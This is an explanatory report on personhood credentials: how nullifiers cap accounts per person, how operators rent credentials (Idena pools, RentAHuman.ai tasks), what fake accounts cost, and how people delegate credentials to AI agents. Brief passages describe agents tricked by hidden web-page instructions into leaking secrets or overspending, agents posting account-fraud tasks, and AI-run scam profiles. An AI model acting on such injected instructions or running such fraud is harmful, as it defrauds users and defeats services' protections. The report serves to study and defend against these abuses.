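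Frigo and shelat's proof relies on a hash function, so it would remain secure if the discrete logarithm problem were solved. But it proves that an ECDSA signature is valid, and anyone who could solve that problem could forge a valid signature. States would have to sign their licences again with a post-quantum scheme, and the wallet would need a new circuit to check the new signatures.

Both research designs also depend on structured lattices, and Anthropic's November papers lowered its confidence in these. HAWK, which Anthropic's model weakened in July, is also a lattice scheme. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, told CyberScoop that every round of NIST's evaluation so far had removed at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. The research designs have had no scrutiny comparable to NIST's.

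Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, advises organisations to plan for faster change in *Cryptographic agility* (2026). An issuer can follow this advice fairly easily with its signing key. Nullifiers are much harder to replace, because a forum recognises a banned member only by her nullifier, a number that never changes. If the forum switched to a new kind of nullifier, her new number would match nothing in its records. To keep her out, the forum would have to ask every newcomer for the old nullifier too, along with a proof that both belong to the same person, so it would still be collecting the numbers it was trying to replace.

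## How services limit accounts per person

A nullifier lets a service count how often someone has used a credential there without learning who they are. The service's operators decide what to do with that count. Adler and colleagues illustrate the options with Veritalk, an imaginary social media platform for "real human-to-human discussion" whose users stay anonymous to one another and to the platform.

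### One account or several

The simplest rule is one verified account per credential. Veritalk enforces it by refusing any sign-up whose nullifier it already has on file. The holder can then log in with a password or a passkey (a key stored on her device). If she loses access, she can recover the account by presenting the same nullifier. Mayrhofer and colleagues consider this a benefit because services find account recovery hard and people often lose important data when it fails.

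One account may be too few for someone who wants to discuss local politics under one name and an illness under another. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site could allow each person three accounts, for example, without being able to link them. Mayrhofer and colleagues show how to do this with a counter. The wallet computes each nullifier from the holder's secret, the service's name and a slot number, and Veritalk accepts only slots 1 to 3.

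In the toy example, the bases 4 and 9 gave the woman the nullifiers 18 and 16 at two different services. Slots work the same way. If 4 were Veritalk's base for slot 1 and 9 its base for slot 2, she would have two accounts there, under the nullifiers 18 and 16, and Veritalk could not connect them. A fourth account would need slot 4, which Veritalk would refuse. The wallet can also hide the slot number and prove only that it is in the permitted range. Otherwise Veritalk would learn that an account in slot 3 belongs to one of the few people who wanted three accounts.

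Unlinkable accounts weaken enforcement, because Veritalk could ban one of her accounts without being able to find the other two. Veritalk could instead use a single nullifier for all three accounts and count them. It would then know which accounts share an owner and could close them together.

### Labels, rankings and caps

Veritalk could accept people without credentials but label verified accounts, show their posts more prominently or let users hide unverified accounts. If its list of popular posts counted only shares by verified accounts, an operator who reshared a post from 5,000 accounts but had only one credential would add one share instead of 5,000. Harmless automated accounts, such as one that posts weather warnings, could stay.

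A label might also improve conversations, since people sometimes wrongly accuse real users of being bots. Adler and colleagues hope that people will trust users more if they know those users are people, and cite research in which people responded more empathetically to users whose profile picture showed a face. That evidence is indirect because a label doesn't show a face. An AI may also have written the post beside the label.

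Some limits apply to actions instead of accounts. Veritalk can easily limit posts to 20 a day, because it can count each account's posts and has already limited the number of accounts. For an anonymous poll, it can ask for a nullifier computed from the poll's name. Each credential then allows one vote, and Veritalk can't match the votes with accounts or with votes in other polls. A company could similarly give each person one free trial, and a ticket seller could limit purchases by touts.

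Limiting each person to one vote does not guarantee a sensible result. Adler and colleagues mention an online poll to name a new flavour of Mountain Dew, in which "Hitler did nothing wrong" was among the leading entries. Credentials would stop a prankster from voting repeatedly, but a large crowd of pranksters could still vote once each.

The wallet can renew an allowance every month by including the month when it calculates the holder's nullifier, so that each month produces a new one. Porcelli's tokens also renew the allowance, because an issuer gives each holder a fixed number of them per period. Each token opens one session at a site, and the site decides how long a session lasts and how fast the visitor may load pages. Someone with 30 tokens, at a site that allows two-hour sessions and 100 pages an hour, could load at most 6,000 pages there in the period, even if a program did the loading.

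If a nullifier changed every month, a banned member could return the next month. Veritalk could use monthly nullifiers for allowances but would need permanent ones for accounts.

### Refusing a suspended holder

When Veritalk closes an account for abuse, it adds the nullifier to a list of banned numbers, so a new username, phone or network address won't get the owner back in. At present, banned users can often get back in for a while by changing their network address or browser settings. An underground trade in registering accounts was also worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, according to one estimate cited by Adler and colleagues.

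Some platforms check only the accounts they suspect. In October 2026, X began requiring flagged accounts to pass a test showing that the user is a real person, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Such a test may stop an unattended bot, but one person running 50 accounts could presumably pass it for each of them. X comes closer to a limit per person in Community Notes, where volunteers add context to posts, because each contributor needs a unique phone number. However, phone numbers are much easier to collect than personhood credentials.

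An effective ban also does more harm to someone who broke a rule by accident, because they can no longer start again with a new account. Adler and colleagues therefore want services to make sure that users can find and understand the rules beforehand. Veritalk could also make most suspensions temporary by deleting the number from its list after, say, six months.

Blind-signed tokens carry no pseudonym, so they don't allow bans like this. In Porcelli's design, a site can end an abusive session, but it can't tell the issuer who should stop receiving tokens.

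### The case for several issuers

If Veritalk accepts credentials from several issuers, a banned member who has a credential from another issuer can use it to rejoin. Adler and colleagues accept this weakness because they consider the alternatives worse.

| | Unlimited credentials | One credential from a single issuer | One credential from each of several issuers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | Little restraint, because a banned user can get another credential | Strongest restraint, with one credential per person | A few credentials per person |
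| Privacy | The issuer needs no records for catching duplicates | The issuer must be able to recognise everyone it has enrolled | Each issuer must recognise its own holders, but people can choose whom to trust with their data |
| Power | No issuer controls who can take part | The issuer can exclude someone from every service that requires a credential | Someone refused by one issuer can try another |

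A woman who objects to having her irises scanned has to give in or do without a credential if the only issuer requires a scan. If another issuer accepts passports, she has a choice, and both issuers have a reason to improve. Losing a credential also matters less when she can get one elsewhere. A single issuer would be under more pressure to record which credential belongs to whom, so that it could cancel the lost one before replacing it.

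A limit also makes people less willing to part with a credential, because someone who can get only two or three may later need the one she sells.

But services still decide which issuers to accept. Each issuer Veritalk adds lets in people who couldn't or wouldn't use the others, but also lets some existing members open another account. Adler and colleagues argue that three credentials per person cause far fewer problems than 100, but they don't say how many would be too many. Most honest members will probably stop at one account, so if Veritalk accepted five issuers and held a vote, a manipulator who used all five could cast five votes to most members' one.

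Veritalk can reduce this advantage by choosing issuers that serve different people. If two states each issue credentials only to their own residents, Veritalk can accept both states' residents while giving very few people a second account. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check whether another issuer has already accepted a card. They would need a way to compare records privately, and people who chose one issuer to avoid dealing with another might object.

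### How many people a fake crowd needs

Porcelli gives a formula for the most identities one person can have at a service. Let *k*ᵢ be the number that issuer *i* allows each person there. The person's total, *N*, is then at most the sum over all the issuers that the service accepts:

*N* ≤ Σ *k*ᵢ

Suppose Veritalk accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential. Each person can then have at most three accounts, so an operator who wants 10,000 fake accounts must recruit or defraud at least 3,334 people. That minimum assumes those people have enrolled with all three issuers. If most have enrolled with only one, the operator needs nearly 10,000 people.

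The minimum number of people needed falls as Veritalk accepts more issuers or allows more accounts per credential. It is 1,000 with ten issuers, and 1,112 with three issuers and three accounts per credential. Even so, finding 1,000 people is much harder than opening 10,000 email addresses, which one person can do with a script.

How long those people have to cooperate also matters. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the cost of imitating many participants over a long period. The cost need not rise in proportion to time if an attacker can buy a resource once and reuse it, but it does if every imitated participant requires fresh effort in every period. Limits based on personhood can make the cost rise this way only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

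By this reasoning, Veritalk should keep checking credentials after sign-up. If it checked only at sign-up, 3,334 people could each help the operator for a few minutes, and the operator could then use the accounts for years. With a check every three months, the operator would have to go back to the same people each time.

The limit on accounts per person holds only if every accepted issuer is honest. A dishonest issuer could give one person 1,000 credentials or issue them to people who don't exist, and a service would accept those credentials for as long as it trusted the issuer. Veritalk might notice 20,000 accounts from an issuer that serves a town of 8,000, but it probably wouldn't notice a few hundred extra. An honest issuer can also give someone too many credentials by mistake, because its duplicate check will sometimes miss people.

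### Why current EU wallets don't enforce the bound

The formula also assumes that each person has only one pseudonym at each issuer. As Porcelli notes, the specifications for the EU's identity wallets don't ensure this, because they let users have several pseudonyms at the same service and delete them.

This is a reasonable feature for shopping. Mayrhofer and colleagues give the example of someone who wants separate Amazon accounts for family purchases and business orders. At an issuer of personhood tokens, however, a man could collect his allowance, delete the pseudonym and return as what appears to be a new person. He would have to present his official identity record again each time, but the specifications don't tie the pseudonym to that record. By repeating this enough times, he could collect the allowances meant for 3,334 people.

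The counter described earlier would let each person have a limited number of pseudonyms, provided that each person had only one secret. The European Commission has discussed limited pseudonyms as a defence against troll farms, and the wallet's technical framework still requires them. But the current pseudonym design, which builds on the web standard behind passkeys, doesn't support limited pseudonyms. Member states have to provide wallets by the end of 2026, so the first versions will probably lack this limit.

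### What someone can still do with one account

Verified members of Veritalk can post AI-written text all day without breaking the account limit. They could also swindle people through a verified dating profile run by an AI. Adler and colleagues reply that a swindler with one profile will succeed less often than one with many, and that false stories are less likely to spread without support from other, seemingly independent accounts.

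Their reply is more convincing for propaganda than for fraud. Propaganda often depends on making it look as if many people agree, which one account can't do. But an AI can use one dating profile to talk to hundreds of people at once, so the site would also have to limit how many people each account can contact.

Account limits help least when someone impersonates a particular person, because the credential doesn't include a name. A single fake account in a mayor's name could do serious harm, for instance by announcing on election day that polling stations had closed early.

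Adler and colleagues reply that credentials make a ban on impersonation enforceable. They imagine a company called Likeness Labs, whose customers create talking video avatars of themselves or of fictional characters. The company limits how many avatars each person can authorise, even across several accounts. A customer who copies someone else's likeness uses up part of his allowance, and if the company catches him, it can suspend his credential. Adler and colleagues expect this to deter some people from trying impersonation.

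That seems plausible for people who value their access to the service, but somebody still has to notice the impersonation, and AI makes that harder. Suspension also won't deter a fraudster who expects to make $50,000 from a single victim and then leave. His nullifier is different at every other service, so the unlinkability that protects honest users also lets him start again elsewhere with a clean record. To prove who she is, the real mayor needs another credential that carries her name, which she could use alongside the anonymous one.

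### The 2017 comments on net neutrality

Adler and colleagues say bots submitted the nearly 18 million fake comments in the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on its net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general found about as many fakes among the more than 22 million comments, but they came from several quite different sources.

According to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, a campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC to make repealing the net neutrality rules look popular. It hired marketing companies that copied real people's names and addresses from their files and claimed that those people had agreed to take part. One company used details stolen in a data breach. A 19-year-old in California used fake names to submit another 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules, according to Axios' *Investigation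 shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Investigators could not trace a further 1.6 million, which also supported the rules.

Personhood credentials would have been very effective against the teenager. If the commission had accepted credentials from three issuers and allowed one comment per credential, he could have submitted only three comments. To submit 8.5 million comments, the marketing companies would have needed the credentials of more than 2.8 million people, not just lists of names. The campaign spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment. That budget would have allowed about $1.50 for each person.

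However, the credentials would not have shown whether the names on the comments were genuine. Someone with three credentials could still have submitted three comments in strangers' names. To prevent that, the commission would have had to check names as well, so commenters would have lost their anonymity. Credentials also would not stop an industry from paying willing people to send a prepared letter.

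Requiring credentials in 2017 would also have excluded nearly all of the roughly four million genuine comments, because hardly anyone had a suitable credential. An agency that introduced credentials now could accept comments with and without them and count the two groups separately.

A recent dispute in California shows why it helps to verify commenters when they submit their comments rather than afterward. The board of the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area rejected proposed clean-air rules by 7 votes to 5 after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. Canary Media reports that a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy software firm, to deliver a large volume of emails. CiviClick denies sending any without consent. GovTech reports that the regulator later tried to find out whether the comments were authentic but received too few replies to reach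 a conclusion. If the regulator had accepted credentials from three issuers and allowed one comment per credential, each person could have submitted at most three comments, and it would have known that at least 6,667 people were behind the 20,000 comments.

These estimates come from arithmetic. No published field trial appears to have measured whether personhood credentials reduce deception, and Porcelli calls them "a concept and a framework without a deployment". A trial would need to compare the number of fake accounts before and after a service introduced credentials. Adler and colleagues note that platforms have no standard way to measure this, and that some have restricted researchers' access to data. Refused attempts to return would be easier to count, because each one produces a nullifier already on the banned list. But if fake accounts became rarer on Veritalk, researchers would still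 have to find out whether the operators had given up or moved to a forum without limits.

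## Renting, theft and loss of credentials

An operator who reaches an account limit can rent other people's credentials instead of giving up or moving to another forum.

A personhood credential proves that a person enrolled, perhaps months ago. A valid proof shows a forum only that some device has the secret number from that enrolment. The person who enrolled may still have the device, or may have sold it, lost it or left it with someone who runs racks of devices.

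The seller can let an operator use her credential without giving him the secret. The operator can start a sign-up on his own computer and forward the forum's challenge to the seller's phone, where she taps to approve it. The forum receives the same proof as if she had joined herself. In Porcelli's design, nobody can tell a rented token from one a person has lent to her own software.

Unlinkability makes renting hard to notice. If an operator uses 3,000 rented credentials on Veritalk, the platform sees 3,000 unrelated pseudonyms. It can't find out whether the same 3,000 people also joined ten other forums on the same day. The issuer could recognise the people but doesn't see where they use their credentials. The platform must therefore rely on ordinary clues, such as network addresses and similar posts, which a careful operator can vary.

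### Idena's paid pools

The best evidence on renting comes from Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal share of newly created coins. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reconstructs its history up to May 2022. The account is mostly unflattering, which makes it more credible because Nikulin is a founder of Idena and Berman owns some of its coins.

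Idena tested its participants instead of collecting documents or biometrics. Every one to three weeks, they all had to take the test at the same moment, with two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle was a set of pictures that told a sensible story in one order but not in another. Idena relied on the puzzles to keep out bots and on the simultaneous timing to stop anyone from taking the test twice. A few very quick people may have managed two or three accounts, but bots did not get through during the period studied.

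Idena also made accounts risky to buy. It locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw the stake, which ended the account's verified status. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the stake as soon as the buyer had paid. The buyer would also have to keep passing tests, because an account that missed several lost its status and stake.

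These rules discouraged sales, but operators began paying people to keep taking the tests while the operators held the keys. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people paid in local currency. Some operators altered Idena's software so that participants never saw their keys.

An account earned a median of $14 per test, and sometimes as little as $1.60, for 15 to 30 minutes of work. At the median wages that Ohlhaver and colleagues use, an operator could pay someone about $0.36 for half an hour in Indonesia, or $1.09 in Russia, and keep the rest.

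Idena added watermarks to the tests to alert participants, but the pools kept growing. In March 2021, it let accounts join declared pools, each with only one vote on changes to the system. This made pools visible but also cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%, while the share in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22% to 61%.

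By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of the accounts, or roughly 2,900. To get these figures, Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts and counted those with financial ties as one operator. In every pool, they found signs that somebody other than the members held the keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at once.

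It is less certain how many members the operators exploited, because someone might reasonably give a key to a trusted manager, and the transactions would look the same. The researchers infer exploitation partly because they found no advertising for such a service and no complaints from cheated customers. An Egyptian operator shared images of children taking part, but it is unclear whether the children were paid. The distinction hardly matters to a service that wants a different person behind each account, because one operator controlled the accounts either way.

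Idena paid for every verified account, which gave operators a reason to collect them. A credential that pays nothing would attract less renting until somebody wanted the accounts it opens. But the renting would be harder to detect. Researchers could find Idena's pools because its payments were on a public ledger, and personhood credentials are meant to leave no such record.

### The market for human helpers

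An operator may not need to build his own pool. RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks for people. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly listed there on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through channels intended for software rather than through the website. A person can also use those channels, so this doesn't prove that an AI posted the tasks.

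The study's median price of $25 covers all tasks, including harmless ones, though Porcelli cites it as the median for tasks that include credential fraud. The eight tasks that involved account fraud had a median price of $13. One poster offered up to 100 workers $12 to $15 for each new set of Gmail and Google Voice accounts, and received 87 applications for one such task. Another task offered $150 for a verified account at a financial platform.

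These are asking prices, and workers had filled less than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a task and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. The study has no category for renting personhood credentials, so it shows what people might accept for similar work rather than what a credential would cost.

The evidence on prices for World IDs is weak. According to reports cited by Ohlhaver and colleagues, sellers on Chinese social media were offering verifications from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya in May 2023, and an ID allegedly cost $30 at one point. World, then called Worldcoin, told The Block that some people had received incentives to sign up for IDs that went to someone else's app. World changed its in-person sign-up and replaced fixed QR codes with changing ones.

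*Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the crypto investigator ZachXBT again alleged a black market in verified accounts. According to CoinGape, his evidence included a screenshot of accounts offered for as little as $0.50, but a screenshot doesn't show that the accounts worked or that anyone bought them.

### What 10,000 fake accounts would cost

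At present, an operator usually needs a phone number for each account, and sellers with banks of SIM cards will receive the confirmation texts for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) indexed their prices on more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The average across platforms was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers need photo ID.

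At $0.10 each, 10,000 verifications cost $1,000, but some fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big provider's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the operator has to pay for failures too, 10,000 verified accounts cost between about $1,100 and $4,800.

Suppose that Veritalk asks for personhood credentials instead, accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential. As worked out earlier, an operator then needs at least 3,334 people for 10,000 accounts, or 10,000 people if each has enrolled with only one issuer. The table assumes that:

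- he pays each person once, and the same amount for three credentials as for one;
- the price doesn't rise as he recruits more people;
- finding and managing them costs nothing.

| Price per person | Basis for the price | 3,334 people | 10,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.50 | Lowest alleged price of a World account | $1,667 | $5,000 |
| $2 | Low reward for one Idena test | $6,668 | $20,000 |
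| $13 | Median account-fraud task on RentAHuman.ai | $43,342 | $130,000 |
| $25 | Median of all tasks on RentAHuman.ai | $83,350 | $250,000 |

At a rental price of $13, the accounts would cost at least nine times as much as phone-verified ones, but at $0.50 they might cost no more. The result depends mainly on this price, which nobody has measured for a personhood credential. The last two assumptions make renting look cheaper than it would be. But the three largest Idena operators had about 2,900 accounts between them, so recruiting 3,334 people is plausible.

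The limit deters an operator whose accounts earn less than they cost. The University of Cambridge cites a finding that about $10 buys 200 fake comments, or five cents each. An account that cost $13 would have to post 260 comments to cover its rent, and Veritalk might close it before then. The limit would not deter a romance fraudster who hopes to take $50,000 from one victim and would readily pay $25.

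The broadband industry's 2017 campaign would have needed to rent credentials from 2.8 million people. Its budget came to about $1.50 per person, so it could have afforded only the lowest of these prices. Recruiting that many people would also have been hard to hide.

Renting becomes much cheaper per account if the operator uses each person at many services. Each service applies its limit separately, so one person with one credential can open an account at each of 50 sites. If that person charges $13 for all 50, each account costs the operator $0.26, the same as the average price of an American phone verification. Anton Dek, who helped create the Cambridge index, says phone sellers already do this: "One SIM card can be used for hundreds of different platforms."

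### Expiry and renewed checks

An issuer can limit how long a rented credential works by making it expire. In Porcelli's design, the issuer changes its signing key at the end of each period, and every token signed with the old key stops working. A seller can therefore sell only her allowance for the current period. If that allowance is one account per site, she can't have her own account on that site until the next period, which is a sacrifice only if she wanted to use it.

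Frequent renewal didn't stop renting at Idena, because each test earned another reward that the operator could use to pay the participant again. Frequent renewal would be a greater burden for an operator who earns little from his accounts. If Veritalk required a fresh proof every month and each person charged $13 each time, the $43,342 in the table would become about $520,000 a year. But honest holders have to renew too. An issuer with 18 million holders would process about 49,000 renewals a day if credentials lasted a year, and 600,000 if they lasted a month.

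A repeat face check can confirm that the person using the credential is the one who enrolled. World's existing check, Face Auth, runs on the holder's phone, but World concedes in its white paper, quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues, that nobody can be certain that the phone is running the right software or that its camera images are real.

Two 2026 drafts from World, WIP-201 and WIP-202, move the comparison to the cloud. *BioBind* describes their design as a matching service that runs in an enclave, a sealed part of a server that its operator should not be able to look into. A zero-knowledge proof then ties the result to one credential and to the service's current challenge, so nobody can reuse an old result or apply it to someone else's credential. The drawback is that face images leave the phone, and people have to trust the enclave and its software.

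*BioBind* proposes a certified camera that signs a commitment to the new image. The holder's phone or computer then proves that this image matches the enrolled one, which took about two seconds in tests. The images stay with the holder, but every holder needs such a camera.

Face checks also make mistakes. In a test on photographs from the web, *BioBind*'s software rejected 24 of 3,000 pairs that showed the same person and accepted 29 of 3,000 that showed different people. At that rejection rate, one round of checks on 18 million holders would wrongly reject about 144,000 at the first attempt. Selfies taken for the check would probably give better results.

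Face checks work much better against theft than against renting. A thief who has the phone usually fails the check, but a woman who rents out her credential passes because the face is hers. The operator renting it only has to call her back for the check, as Idena's operators did. Asking for her passport again has the same weakness, because she can scan it herself, and it also makes her show her identity more often.

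Continuous checks make renting more expensive, because the seller has to stay present. According to ForkLog, Zoom can compare a participant's Orb verification, a fresh selfie and the current video frame. But a buyer can pay someone to sit through a call. One task on RentAHuman.ai offered $60 an hour to pose as another person in job interviews and daily meetings. A personhood credential carries no name, so the worker could pass the face check with their own credential while claiming to be someone else.

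### Device binding and tokens that punish misuse

A wallet can keep the credential's key in the phone's security chip, which makes the key very hard to copy. Frigo and shelat's driving-licence proof requires a signature from such a key. An operator then has to collect phones or get each owner to approve every sign-up, which makes it more tedious to use one person's credential at 50 sites.

When a credential is tied to a phone, the holder loses the credential if the phone breaks, and people without a suitable phone can't have one at all. World loosened this link with a 2026 upgrade that lets a holder use several keys, so a World ID is "no longer tied to a single device or application", according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*. This helps people who change phones, but it may also help someone selling a World ID add the buyer's phone.

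Porcelli mentions tokens that reveal their owner if she uses them more than a set number of times in one context. The toy example shows one way to do this. It relies on the fact that a wallet gives away its secret if it answers two challenges with the same random number. Suppose that each token fixes its random number, *r*, in advance, and that the woman spends one token twice. If *r* is 5 and the challenges are 4 and 7, her responses are 6 and 4. The service doesn't know *r*, but it has two equations for her secret, *x*, with numbers that differ by 11 counting as equal:

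*r* + 4*x* = 6

*r* + 7*x* = 4

Subtracting the first from the second gives 3*x* = −2, which is the same as 9, so *x* is 3. The service can compute 2^3 = 8, which is her public key on the issuer's list. If she spends each token only once, the service has one equation with two unknowns and learns nothing about her secret.

These tokens identify the person who rented an allowance to an operator if the operator exceeds it, but not if he stays within it. They could also identify an honest holder whose wallet was restored from an old backup and lost its record of which tokens had already been spent.

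Another design discourages selling by putting the seller's secret at risk. If she helps a buyer use her token, the buyer can steal the secret. This is a strong deterrent if the secret also protects her savings, but then a person tricked into helping a swindler could lose their savings too. The deterrent is weak if she doesn't value the secret or understand what it does. Many people in Idena's pools gave operators full control of their accounts, apparently without knowing what the keys were for. Porcelli notes that neither kind of token is part of Privacy Pass, and that both would need new cryptography in the wallet.

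### Replacing a lost credential

Suppose the woman drops her phone in a lake. The issuer can see that she has enrolled, but not which key on its list is hers. If it refuses to replace her credential, she has to do without one. If it gives her another without cancelling the first, anyone can get a second credential by pretending to have lost one.

The issuer can avoid this by making everyone's credential expire on the same day, then clearing both lists and enrolling everyone again. With yearly expiry, someone who loses a phone waits six months on average for a new credential. Expiring credentials more often shortens the wait but requires more renewals.

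The issuer could instead record that 8 belongs to her, so that it can cancel 8 and register a new key. Her proofs would still hide where she uses the credential. But if the cryptography failed, anyone with that record could link her accounts to her name.

A recovery code avoids that record. At enrolment, her phone creates another random secret to serve as the code, which she keeps on paper, and the issuer stores its hash beside 8. If she loses her phone, she sends the code and a new public key, and the issuer replaces 8 with the new key without asking who she is. But anyone who finds the paper can do the same, and an operator who rents her credential can demand the code as well.

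A biometric issuer can recognise a returning user without a code. According to The Block, World said that users could reclaim an ID by being scanned again at an Orb. To allow this, World has to find out which credential to cancel, but its duplicate search reveals only whether a match exists. Reclaiming also makes an ID risky to buy, because the seller can take the money and then reclaim the ID. It does little to prevent renting, because the seller wants the payments to continue. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that an attacker who had someone's iris data and could fool the Orb might take over that person's ID by reclaiming it.

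Cancelling a stolen credential doesn't close the accounts a thief has opened with it. Veritalk identifies each account only by its nullifier, so it can't tell which ones came from the cancelled key. The accounts stay open until Veritalk asks for a fresh proof.

The replacement credential can keep the old secret or use a new one. With a new secret, the woman has a new nullifier at every service, so she can't use it to recover her old accounts. The new nullifier may help her if a thief got her banned, but a man banned for abuse could also report his phone stolen and return with a clean record. Requiring the old secret would stop him, but honest holders would need a backup of it, and after a theft the thief might have a copy too.

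An issuer can limit the damage by limiting replacements. Suppose each of Veritalk's three issuers replaces one lost credential per person per year, with a new secret. If Veritalk checks credentials only at sign-up, each person can open six accounts in a year instead of three, and an operator who wants 10,000 accounts needs only 1,667 people. If Veritalk keeps checking, the accounts opened with cancelled credentials fail the next check, leaving each person with three.

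## Credentials for AI agents that act for a person

A credential holder may also let an AI agent act for her openly. An agent that sells her old bicycle doesn't need to pass as human, but a buyer will want to know whether it is acting for a real person.

Adler and colleagues foresaw a fraud that exploits this uncertainty, in which a swindler's agent admits to being an AI but claims to act for a person who doesn't exist. Laws that make bots disclose that they are bots would not stop this fraud, because the agent already does so. The US bills that Adler and colleagues reviewed did not require anyone to disclose an agent's principal, the person it acts for.

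One example is TradeHub, an imaginary marketplace where people buy and sell anonymously. Users' AI assistants post listings, negotiate prices and arrange meetings. Then agents appear whose supposed owners may not exist. Checking everyone's identity documents would put off honest users, so TradeHub uses personhood credentials to find out which agents have a real person behind them.

One person with many agents can also manipulate prices. A buyer could have ten agents make low offers for a guitar to make the seller think it is worth less. A seller could have ten agents pretend to compete for it. If TradeHub can tell that the ten agents act for the same person, it can treat their offers as one without learning who that person is.

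### How a holder delegates to an agent

Adler and colleagues don't specify a protocol, but the proof from the toy example can be adapted. Suppose the woman's nullifier at TradeHub is 18.

1. Her agent creates its own pair of keys and sends the public one to her wallet.
2. Her wallet proves to TradeHub that she holds a valid credential and that 18 is her nullifier. When it computes the challenge by hashing, it includes the agent's public key and an expiry date. If someone substituted another key, the challenge would change and the equations would no longer balance.
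3. TradeHub stores the agent's key beside 18. If it allows three agents per person, it refuses a fourth key for 18.
4. The agent signs its listings and offers with its own key. TradeHub checks each signature and counts the action against the allowance for 18.
5. If the agent cheats a buyer and the woman doesn't put things right, TradeHub suspends 18. All her agents there stop working, and she can't authorise another until the suspension ends.

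The agent never receives her secret, which it might otherwise reveal if instructions hidden in a web page tricked it.

In March 2026, World released a beta version of AgentKit, a toolkit that lets people delegate their World ID to agents, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Exa, a search tool for agents, accepts AgentKit. The World ID holder first registers the agent's blockchain account in a shared registry called AgentBook, according to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*. When the agent asks for a free search, Exa sends it a challenge to sign, looks up the account in AgentBook and finds an anonymous number, the humanId, for the person behind the agent.

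Each person gets 100 free searches a month, however many agents they have. Someone with 50 agents would have two searches for each, and an operator who wanted 10,000 free searches a month would need 100 people.

World also tested the limit by offering 500 hats that agents had to find and order online, with at most one per verified human. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that buyers in four countries claimed all 500, and that creating extra agents did not entitle anyone to an extra hat. This shows that the counting works, but not that the limit would hold against rented credentials, since few people would rent one to get a hat.

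AgentKit seems to reduce privacy somewhat. World ID's usual nullifier depends on the user, the service and the action, according to docs.rs' *world id primitives*, but a lookup in AgentBook, as Exa describes it, depends only on the agent's account. Two services that looked up the same woman's agents would find the same humanId and could match their records. The five steps above avoid this if her agent uses a different key at each service.

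### What an agent's silence reveals

Adler and colleagues argue that verification could work even if TradeHub made it voluntary, based on a result from economics known as unraveling. People who are willing to answer for their agents have a good reason to verify them, because buyers will trust those agents more. The remaining agents are then less trustworthy on average, so buyers become warier of them, and any honest owners who are left have a stronger reason to verify too. Eventually, only owners with something to hide leave their agents unverified.

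The argument assumes that honest owners can easily verify their agents. Suppose TradeHub has 1,000 agents, of which 900 are honest and 100 fraudulent, and no fraudster has a credential. If every honest owner verifies, all the unverified agents are fraudulent. If only 95% do, 45 of the 145 unverified agents are honest, or nearly a third. If half do, 450 of the 550 unverified agents are honest. That is 82%, not much lower than the 90% among all agents, so a missing credential is very weak evidence of fraud.

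For now, very few people could verify an agent with World ID. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb, and the 18 million people World says it has verified are about one in 450 worldwide. As more people enrol, the lack of a credential will become better evidence of fraud, but it will also do more harm to honest people who still can't enrol or who distrust every issuer.

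Verification isn't proof of honesty either, since a fraudster can use his own credential or a rented one.

A service can limit the disadvantage of staying unverified by offering verified agents a benefit instead of shutting out the others. At Exa, for example, an unregistered agent can still search but has to pay.

### Naming the principal

Suspending an anonymous seller doesn't help a buyer who wants to sue over an $800 camera that never arrived. The law on who is responsible for an AI agent's acts is fairly settled, but a court still has to find out who deployed the agent. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, cites US statutes and a 2024 United Nations model law that attribute an automated agent's acts to the person who deploys it. One of the statutes calls such an agent "a tool of the person".

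*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify the person an AI agent acts for. The lead author, Tobin South, also worked on the 2024 white paper. The design extends two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to her data at another, as when a calendar reads her flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect adds an ID token, a signed record with information about the user.

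In this design, the woman logs in to an identity provider and registers her agent there. She then signs a delegation token, which refers to her own ID token and to a similar token describing the agent. It can also list what the agent may do and when its permission expires. A service checks all three tokens before it lets the agent act.

Suppose she wants the agent to book a flight for at most $400. If she states this limit only in her instructions, the agent might misread them, or a malicious web page might trick it into spending more. If the limit is in the token, the booking site can refuse to sell the agent a more expensive ticket. South and colleagues suggest that an AI could translate her plain-language instructions into formal rules for her to approve. They warn that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them without reading. Formal rules work better for limiting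 access to particular files or accounts than for defining an open-ended task.

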